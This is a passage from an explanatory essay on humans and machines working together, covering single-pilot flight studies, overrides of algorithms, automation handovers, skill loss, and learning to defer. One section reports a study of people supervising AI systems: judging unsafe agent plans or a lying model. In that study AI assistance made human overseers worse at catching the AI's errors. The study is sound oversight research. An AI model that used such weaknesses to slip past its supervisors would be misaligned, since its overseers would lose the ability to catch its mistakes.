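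*Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) uses accident records and cites American figures for pilots who became incapacitated in the 1980s. On charter and similar flights, there were 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. On scheduled airlines, there were 51 cases, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft each time.

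Like all accident data, the charter figure may miss cases that ended well, such as a lone pilot who felt faint but landed safely. The airline figure is more reliable. By the 3/n rule, 51 recoveries without a failure suggest that the second pilot fails in fewer than about 6 per cent of such cases. An airline crash is hard to overlook, so any missing cases are likely to be recoveries, and counting them would lower that limit further.

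The researchers also surveyed pilots about problems that never reach an accident report. Pilots said they noticed a subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, or once or twice a year for somebody who flies 800 hours a year. The survey did not define the term, so the answers probably include colleagues who were merely very tired. Still, the results suggest that the second pilot often watches over a colleague who is not at their best.

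The main risk assessment, *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), found three main obstacles. The first was noticing that the lone pilot is ill. In a simulation study, colleagues took an average of 90 seconds to notice. A colleague can see sweating or odd behaviour and ask about it. Cameras and heart monitors were not yet as accurate, especially when the incapacitation was partial.

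Sleep was another problem, because people can think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after waking, and they misjudge how well they have recovered. The researchers' trial procedure barred the woken pilot from acting or deciding anything for 15 minutes, but most participants found this hard to obey in an emergency. The captain of Flight 447 had been away for only about ten minutes and still couldn't catch up with the situation.

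The third obstacle was that nobody checks a lone pilot's decisions. In one simulated medical emergency, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport, and the crew corrected the choice only after the second pilot returned. A second pilot doesn't always catch a mistake, however. Two pilots were at the controls of Flight 447 when it stalled. The researchers found no technology that could replace the check for all decisions. They also noted that toilet breaks were a more basic difficulty, because healthy pilots go about every two hours on average and the trial shifts lasted two and a half hours.

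Not all the evidence went against the idea. In one simulator experiment, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a period in which one pilot flew while the other rested. But the fire began only after the resting pilot was awake and back in the cockpit, so the experiment did not test the hardest part, which is waking and returning during an emergency. It also had few participants, like most simulator experiments on surprise.

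Rutten and colleagues concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is a weaker claim than that one pilot would be more dangerous. The researchers could not assess how well the manufacturers' planned systems would work because they had not been given the details. They also found situations in which a lone pilot would be worse off, but could not weigh these against possible benefits, such as better-rested pilots at landing. EASA had put the burden of proof on those who wanted the change, which is reasonable when a failure could kill hundreds of people and the existing system has a very good record.

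Pilots' unions welcomed the result. The European Cockpit Association said the finding could not be clearer and considered the plan stalled, at least for now, according to FLYER. In *New Aeromedical Study Raises Critical Safety Concerns Over Proposed Reduced Crew Operations* (2025), the American union ALPA called two well-trained and rested pilots the most important safety feature on any airline flight. The international pilots' federation IFALPA went further in a paper for the United Nations' aviation body, arguing that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot without compromising safety. The European study doesn't support such a general claim, because it assessed current technology. The unions also have an interest in protecting jobs, as manufacturers do in selling aircraft.

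The manufacturers didn't give up on single-pilot operations. AFM's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) reported that Airbus was expected to continue its research. AFM linked the pause to union opposition, but EASA attributes it to the study and says it expected the result.

EASA now wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors the pilots' alertness, and to prove its benefits on ordinary two-pilot flights before anyone considers removing a pilot. Those flights could provide some of the figures that accident reports lack. If the system recorded every alert, researchers could count how often it detected a drowsy pilot before the other pilot did, how often the other pilot noticed first, and how often the system raised a false alarm.

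## Studies of people and machines working together

The fourth claim in the old argument is that a person and a machine working together combine the strengths of both. To test it, researchers need to measure the accuracy of the person alone, the machine alone, and the two together on the same cases. Accident reports can't settle it, because nobody knows how the pilot or the computer would have done alone. In studies, the pair has on average done better than the person alone but worse than the better of the two working alone.

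### The broken leg

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl described a kind of case in which a person should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that the professor broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula, because the injury decides the matter and broken legs are so rare that the formula's data probably contain too few to affect its prediction.

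The person in this example has better information, but not necessarily better judgment. In *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues (2022) list such information among the main reasons to expect people and machines to complement each other. A doctor, for instance, can see how ill a patient looks even if nobody has recorded it. They also point out that people reason about causes, which is why a person can tell that the broken leg matters without data on how often people with broken legs go to the cinema. A modern language model would very probably infer this too, if told about the leg.

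An override (a person's decision to reject the machine's recommendation) helps only if people can tell real broken legs from imagined ones. Suppose a formula is wrong in 10 cases out of 1,000. A person corrects 8 of those errors but also overrules the formula in 2 per cent of the cases it got right, which adds about 20 new errors. Errors rise from 10 to about 22. When there are only two possible answers, overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right, which is harder to achieve as the formula gets better. Novelty detectors have the same problem when new cases are rare.

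In 1989, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed nearly 100 studies, mostly of psychological and medical judgments, in the journal *Science*. Statistical methods had done at least as well as the experts in almost every study. In one, a statistical rule detected mental decline caused by brain damage with 83 per cent accuracy. Experienced clinicians were right 58 per cent of the time without the rule's answers and 75 per cent of the time with them, so they would have done better still by copying the rule. Dawes and colleagues concluded that experts find too many exceptions and might do better if they overrode such rules less often.

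### Managers and judges who overrule the machine

Later researchers looked at overrides in everyday work. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers could still hire anyone, and the researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant and left a higher-rated one unhired, such as a yellow over a green.

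The test helped predict how long workers would stay. Among workers who had already left, greens had stayed 12 days longer than yellows, and yellows 18 days longer than reds, in jobs that typically lasted about three months. In an earlier draft, Hoffman and colleagues estimated that introducing the test lengthened employment by about 15 per cent. But managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even when their applicants had similar scores. At the firms that measured output, the exceptions did not seem to bring in more productive workers either.

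This suggests that many exceptions came from bias or mistakes. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the researchers couldn't see job offers. If every green applicant turned the job down, a manager who then hired a yellow one would wrongly appear to have made an exception. The result also concerns managers' averages, so some individual exceptions may have been good.

Bail decisions are harder to score because nobody finds out whether a defendant kept in jail would have turned up in court. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed statistical methods to deal with the missing outcomes and applied them to judges in one American city. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse when they overrode the algorithm than it would have done, and most chose their overrides no better than at random.

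The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues found signs that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and reacted less strongly to striking events. So bail hearings do include broken-leg cases, and some people can recognise them. A court could in principle let only these judges overrule the algorithm, but it would first have to check that they still beat the algorithm on later cases, since a few of them may just have been lucky.

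Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. This fits the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, who may, for example, expect more blame for a release that turns out badly if it went against the recommendation.

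One child protection study with more encouraging results examined something closer to an unforeseen failure. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault made a risk-scoring tool display wrong scores for some reports of child abuse or neglect. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. The staff could also compare the score with the caller's account of what had happened, and people are much more likely to catch a machine's mistake when they have information that the machine lacks.

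### The higher the tree

Judges and managers usually have time to think before they override a system. A person who has to take over from one often has only seconds, and wasn't doing the job a moment earlier. Wickens, in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, a presentation on half a century of research, relates the danger of such handovers to the degree of automation. At a low degree, a system filters information or suggests a diagnosis. At a higher degree it recommends an action, and at the highest it acts by itself. The more a system does, the more it helps while it works and the worse people cope when it fails. Wickens calls this the lumberjack analogy, because a taller tree falls harder.

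The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues, which covered 18 experiments. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved, but people understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed. These losses were greatest when the automation went from helping people analyse information to choosing the action for them. A designer who wants people to handle exceptions should therefore let them keep making some routine decisions.

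Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning did not find this trade-off when they tested licensed operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear power plant. Many of the earlier experiments used simplified tasks, often with students, so the average may not apply to professionals who know their plant well.

Rare failures are especially hard to prepare for, because most users never see one. If a system fails once in 1,000 uses, someone who has used it 500 times has a 61 per cent chance of never having seen a failure. Like the students who pressed buttons to learn the odds, people who haven't seen a failure learn from experience to expect the system to work every time. Wickens recommends showing people a failure during training, so that they don't see their first one in real use.

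He also recommends making automation more transparent, for example by displaying the raw data or how reliable the system is. In a review of 15 studies, 12 found that transparency reduced the harm from failures, and none found that it increased the harm. Explanations may be less safe than raw data, which let people check the machine's work, because a fluent explanation may persuade them that they don't need to. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which explaining an AI's recommendation didn't reduce people's overreliance on it, and in some cases increased it.

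### Drivers who take back the wheel

Cars that drive themselves only part of the time rely on people to take over. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton of the University of Southampton tested 26 drivers in a simulated car travelling at 70 miles an hour. When the car asked them to take over in non-emergency conditions, they took between about 2 and 26 seconds. A car at that speed covers about 800 metres in 26 seconds. A system that allowed only as much time as the average driver needs would give the slowest drivers far too little.

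Natasha Merat of the University of Leeds and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed about 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking over from an automated system. People can react much faster when they have to. But when Christian Gold and colleagues in Munich gave drivers five seconds' warning of an obstacle instead of seven, the drivers decided sooner but generally chose and carried out their manoeuvres less well.

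These drivers knew that they were in an experiment, and the car signaled when they had to take over. It is harder to notice the need to take over without a warning. A car could avoid the problem by slowing down or parking when nobody responds, but stopping can also cause trouble, as it did in San Francisco during the blackout.

### Which skills fade

Bainbridge argued that automation removes the practice people need for emergencies. Steve Casner and three colleagues tested this in 2014 by asking 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots had mostly kept their skill at handling the controls and scanning the instruments, even though many said they seldom practised. But they often had trouble with the thinking that goes with flying by hand, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out what to do next and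 recognising a failed instrument.

This result is awkward for the old formula, which relies on people to work out what is happening in an emergency, while hand control is easier to automate. On Air France 447, the pilots had more difficulty understanding the situation than moving the stick. Practising diagnosis may therefore prepare pilots for emergencies better than practising manual landings, although the study was small and had no group of pilots who had never used automation.

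In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four centres in Poland where doctors had begun using AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. They compared only examinations done without the AI, before and after it was introduced. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

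The drop of 6 percentage points could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5, and lost skill may not be the only cause. The researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and the doctors' workload or mix of patients may have changed. After the AI was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before. If lost skill were the whole explanation, the AI would have made up for only part of the loss, even though it was built to spot these growths. A trial that withheld the AI from some doctors for a year would be a better test.

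### When the pair beats both

The broadest evidence on the fourth claim comes from a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which combined 370 measured effects from 106 experiments. People working with AI did considerably better than people alone. But on average they did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations, which statisticians consider a small effect.

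When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination tended to beat both, but when the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. People who know a task well enough to beat the AI can probably also tell when it is wrong. The losses came mainly from tasks in which people had to make a decision. Tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, seemed to go better, but they accounted for only about a tenth of the effects.

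People and machines may work together better on creative tasks than on decisions because they can divide creative work into parts. Collins (2017), in *Getting the right human-machine mix*, quotes the designer Don Norman's example of a calculator, which does the sums while a person decides which sums are worth doing. Neither has to check the other's work. In most decision experiments, both answer the same question and somebody has to choose between the answers.

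In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) worked out when such choices make a pair more accurate than either member alone. If the pair changes nothing when both agree, two conditions must hold. The machine must be wrong in more than half of the cases where the final answer matches the person's instead of the machine's, and the person must be wrong in more than half of the cases where it matches the machine's instead. They checked this on seven medical studies in which doctors gave an answer, saw the AI's and then made a final decision. The last column, calculated from their counts, shows how often doctors who kept their answer against the AI's were right.

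| Task | Doctors alone (% right) | AI alone (% right) | Together (% right) | Overrides that were right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76 | 80 | 77 | 46 |
| Heart traces | 59 | 70 | 66 | 41 |
| Bleeding risk in the gut | 73 | 83 | 78 | 39 |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78 | 81 | 80 | 49 |
| Spinal fractures | 79 | 78 | 88 | 83 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83 | 80 | 84 | 59 |
| Growths in the bowel | 77 | 73 | 80 | 79 |

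The results match the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found. Doctors working with the AI did better than either did alone in the three studies in which doctors were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone in the other four.

Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong machine discourages people from correcting it. Their counts suggest a simpler explanation, that doctors in the four unsuccessful studies lost accuracy mainly by rejecting good advice. Doctors who had been right when the AI was wrong kept their answer at least 84 per cent of the time, so they weren't giving in too easily. When the AI was right and they were wrong, they kept their answer between 59 and 84 per cent of the time. In the studies of spinal fractures and bowel growths, doctors rejected good advice only about a fifth of the time.

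Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI. All seven used familiar conditions, so they show how doctors treat advice in general, but not how they treat it when a case is new.

A pair can also go wrong because both members use the same evidence. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 50 per cent chance of having a disease, and a blood test then raises the odds to four to one, or 80 per cent. An AI given the same test result also reports 80 per cent. If the doctor treats this as fresh evidence, she multiplies the odds by four again and reaches sixteen to one, or 94 per cent. Amin and colleagues show mathematically that this double counting can make an informative machine harmful to the person it advises. In their model, a machine helps most when its information overlaps least with the person's, as it did for the child-protection staff.

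### A ceiling of 78 per cent

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how much a person and an AI model could gain by working together if somebody always knew which one to believe. They collected 3,957 questions of the kind people face when supervising AI systems, such as whether an AI agent's plan is dangerous or whether a model is lying. Three paid participants from an online platform answered each question, and the most common answer counted as the human one. The table compares these answers with those of Sonnet, an Anthropic model, as percentages of all questions.

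| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8 | 12.7 |
| People wrong | 15.5 | 22.0 |

People were right 62.5 per cent of the time and the AI 65.3 per cent. Someone who chose the right answer whenever either had it would score 78.0 per cent, nearly 13 points more than the AI. This is evidence for the third claim, that each gets right some of what the other gets wrong. But both were wrong on the same question more often than chance would predict. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 13 per cent of the questions instead of 22, and the person choosing between their answers would have scored 87 per cent.

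Probably no method could close the 13-point gap completely, because some of the right answers in the study must have been lucky guesses, which can't be identified in advance. If two people answered yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, each would score 50 per cent on average. Choosing the right answer whenever either of them gave it would score 75 per cent, even though neither knew anything.

The methods the researchers tried closed almost none of the gap. They first gave people help from an AI, in two versions. In one, people saw up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short argument. In the other, the AI split the question into smaller ones and filled in those it was confident about. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7 and 64.5 per cent. But on questions the AI got wrong when it worked alone, people's accuracy fell from about 36 per cent without help to between 21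 and 22 per cent with it. The help made people's answers more like the AI's, so people were less useful for correcting its mistakes.

In one collection of plans, people recognised 89.7 per cent of the unsafe ones without help, but 81.2 and 84.9 per cent with the two kinds of help. The comparison wasn't a randomised experiment, and in two of the collections the AI that helped people could not search the web, while the AI working alone could. This may explain some of the worst results, such as a 26-point drop on one set of factual questions.

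Shi and colleagues tried to choose between answers that people and AI had already given, mostly by comparing how confident each seemed. They tested 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and source of human answers. Even when they picked the best-performing rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average result was 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources alone. The confidence measures didn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. The AUROC was 0.73 for the AI's stated confidence and 0.64 for agreement among the three people, where guessing gives 0.5.

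The volunteers were not specialists, and the researchers chose tasks that their screening model got wrong at least 30 per cent of the time. Experts might have known better when to trust themselves, as the best bail judges did. Still, the study shows that people and machines can make different errors and have complementary knowledge, yet a supervisor may have no way of using that knowledge.

### Learning to defer

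Choosing by confidence is a simple form of a method called learning to defer, which sends each case to whoever is expected to do better on it. Let e_M(x) be the machine's expected error rate on a case with features x, and e_P(x) the person's. The rule is:

send the case to the person if e_P(x) < e_M(x), and otherwise let the machine decide

Suppose a hospital has two kinds of X-ray, with these invented error rates.

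| X-ray | Share of cases | Machine's errors | Doctor's errors | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a metal implant | 90% | 2% | 5% | Machine |
| With a metal implant | 10% | 20% | 8% | Doctor |

The machine alone would be wrong on 3.8 per cent of all cases and the doctor alone on 5.3 per cent. Under the rule, 2.6 per cent of cases go wrong. The rule assigns cases by comparing the two error rates, so the machine may keep cases on which it is often wrong. If doctors were wrong on 30 per cent of X-rays with implants, the machine should keep those X-rays even though it is wrong on 20 per cent of them.

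To learn the rule, engineers need past cases that record the machine's answer, a person's answer and the truth. A model then estimates both error rates from the features of each new case. In 2023 Krishnamurthy Dvijotham of Google DeepMind and colleagues tested such a system on past records from British breast screening. It reduced false alarms by 25 per cent without missing more cancers, and doctors would have read about a third as many images. This is a good result for a rare condition with plenty of data. But the researchers used doctors' old decisions, so they had to assume that doctors would decide the same way after the system changed their work.

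People may do worse or better when a machine handles the easy cases. A doctor who sees only the difficult X-rays gets less practice at recognising what is normal. But people find more targets when targets are common, and removing the easy cases makes targets more common. Amin and colleagues note that research on learning to defer generally treats people's behaviour as fixed, so it can't show which effect would be larger.

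The rule is weakest for the cases that the old argument is about. Suppose the hospital gets an X-ray of a patient whose heart is on the right, and its records include no such patient. Nobody can calculate e_M or e_P for that group, so the system has to estimate them from the most similar cases. Because the patient has no implant, the system may estimate an error rate of 2 per cent for the machine and 5 per cent for the doctor, and leave the case with the machine. But the machine might get nearly every such X-ray wrong, while a doctor would see at once what was unusual.

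A few examples would not help much. If the records contained ten such patients and neither the doctor nor the machine had made a mistake on any of them, the true error rate of each could still be as high as 26 per cent, which leaves little basis for deciding which to trust. Engineers could add a novelty detector that sends every unfamiliar X-ray to a doctor, but it would also send some familiar ones by mistake. Learning to defer is a good way to divide cases that resemble past ones, including many rare events, between people and machines, but it can't reliably send unprecedented cases to a person.

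### The machine as the backup

In all these designs, the person steps in when the machine can't handle a situation. Engineers can also reverse the roles, as they did with the F-16's ground collision avoidance system. The machine, which doesn't get bored, then steps in only in an emergency. The person does the routine work, so they stay in practice and don't have to take over in a hurry from a system they have only been watching.

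In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared the crash records of American cars with and without collision warnings and automatic emergency braking. Cars that only warned the driver had 27 per cent fewer crashes into the vehicle in front than cars with neither system, while cars that also braked by themselves had 50 per cent fewer. Automatic braking avoids the delay while a surprised driver works out what the warning means. Buyers of safer cars may also drive more carefully, but Cicchino allowed for some such differences.

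An automated backup can be weak in the same conditions as the person it supports. Cicchino found 27 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes overall with braking systems that detect pedestrians, but no sign of a benefit in the dark on unlit roads, where drivers also see worst.

In a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 105,000 women, two radiologists read the images for half the women, as is usual. For the other half, an AI system scored each image for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of these images, and two read those with the highest scores. The radiologists using AI found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings and hardly more false alarms. The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it does not show whether radiologists using AI do better than AI alone.

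The timing of advice may also matter. Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgment before showing them the machine's, so that the machine's errors can't influence it. They also cite an earlier experiment in which people relied on AI more appropriately when it gave them search results and evidence without a verdict. Neither idea fully solves the problem. The doctors in all seven of the medical studies answered first, and in four of those studies the doctors and machine together still did worse than the machine alone.

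A backup works best when the danger is easy to measure and one simple action usually prevents it. Such a backup, like the F-16's system, can handle some events that nobody foresaw. An automatic emergency brake could stop a car short of a fishing boat in the road if its sensors registered the boat as an obstacle. The driver would still have to decide whether to drive round it, and the road beyond might be under water.
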